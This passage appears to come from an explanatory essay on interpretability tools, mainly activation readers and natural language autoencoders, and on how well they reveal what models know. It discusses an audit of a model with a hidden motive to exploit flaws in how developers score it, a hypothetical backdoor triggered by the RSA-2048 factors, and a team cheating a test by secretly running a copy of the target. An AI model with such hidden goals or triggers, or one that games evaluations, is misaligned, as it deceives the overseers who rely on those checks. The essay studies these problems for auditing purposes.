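A reader is itself a language model, so it could answer well from its own knowledge without learning anything from the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate readers, such as what currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. A reader that saw Llama's activations was right 64% of the time on average, and so was Llama when it saw only the text. With another model, Ministral, accuracy was 61% with the activations and 68% with only the text.

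The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then had a model answer the questions using the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the reader. A reader could therefore do well by recovering the prompt, which the researchers already have, and then working out the answer itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people to separate the two sources of knowledge. When the foods, sports and countries in the biographies were also made up, the readers got every question wrong. In a version with fewer possible answers, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information. The readers still got every question wrong, even after the researchers trained them on the biographies too. When the people had ordinary names but randomly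 assigned traits, the readers' answers fitted stereotypes about the names better than what the target had learned.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of this test with random traits for 100 people. Their reader had never seen the biographies, and its accuracy was about 14% on three open models, versus about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. So readers can get some knowledge from activations that isn't in the text or in their own weights. But asking the open models directly was much more accurate, since they answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

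The same question arises for a test in which auditors looked for a model's hidden motive, which came from invented documents about flaws in how developers score models. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditors could find the motive without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations into separate features, didn't reliably help. But the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents.

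The activations seem to have mattered anyway, because autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't describe the scoring flaws as a general phenomenon, although they also started as copies of that model. If the verbaliser were only repeating information inherited from that model, the choice of layer should have made little difference. But such checks are hard to do well, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the text as a reason these readers are difficult to evaluate.

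### When the score rises and understanding doesn't

Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026) argues that researchers who use interpretability tools to improve safety measurements judge their work by two standards, how much they understand and how good their results are. In practice, Yogesh says, the second replaces the first, because a higher number is easier to recognise as progress. The post's main example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the verbaliser could describe thoughts that the target model never had.

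Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and some of their measurements support the worry. As training improved the reconstructions, the descriptions became more informative on several tests but less well written. The share of false claims about the text stayed about the same. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

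The Russian replies are a good answer to the strongest version of Yogesh's criticism. The researchers learned why the model misbehaved, and their explanation was convincing because they confirmed it by finding the faulty data, a check that didn't depend on the autoencoder's score.

When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason, but Huang and colleagues' reader mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of 50 cases, but it could have had no effect on the refusal, like h in the second circuit. Llama also tends to say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and here the reader mentioned dates about 30% of the time. Earlier researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates, and the mistake went away. The dates explanation is much better supported than the legal one because changing the network changed the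 behaviour.

### How much the stricter tests add

Predicting the effects of internal changes can reveal differences between networks that predicting their ordinary outputs cannot. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 always gives the same output as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1, but adding 1 to the hidden value raises the first network's output by 3 and the second's by 1.

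This information also helps to predict what further training will do. For an input of 1, the first network's hidden value is 2, and each unit added to it raises the output by 3. The training step described earlier, which had a step size of 0.01, therefore raises the first network's output by about 0.01 × (2² + 3²) = 0.13. The corresponding numbers for the second network are 6 and 1, so its output rises by about 0.01 × (6² + 1²) = 0.37. In larger networks too, the first training step depends on the activations and on how small changes to them would affect the output. Someone who could forecast both throughout the network could calculate that step, and could see that two models with the same outputs will start to relearn Korean at different speeds. They would need new forecasts for every later step, since the weights would have changed.

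Edits could also expose some behaviour that an examiner can't trigger with a prompt. If a model misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, it must have some internal signal that the factors are correct. An examiner could switch that signal on without knowing the factors, but would have to find it first, and random edits are very unlikely to activate it. Activation readers may not help find it, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might be unable to put a hidden trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

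A team that secretly runs a copy of the target would pass a test with edits as easily as a test without them, by making the same edits to the copy. Turner's rule about helpers would also stop developers from using most readers in the test, because they couldn't predict what the readers would write. Outside the test, developers can use readers to get ideas about what to look for. If a reader's output describes the model as planning to end a line with "rabbit", the developers can write down what they expect to happen when they replace that plan with another, then make the change and check their prediction.
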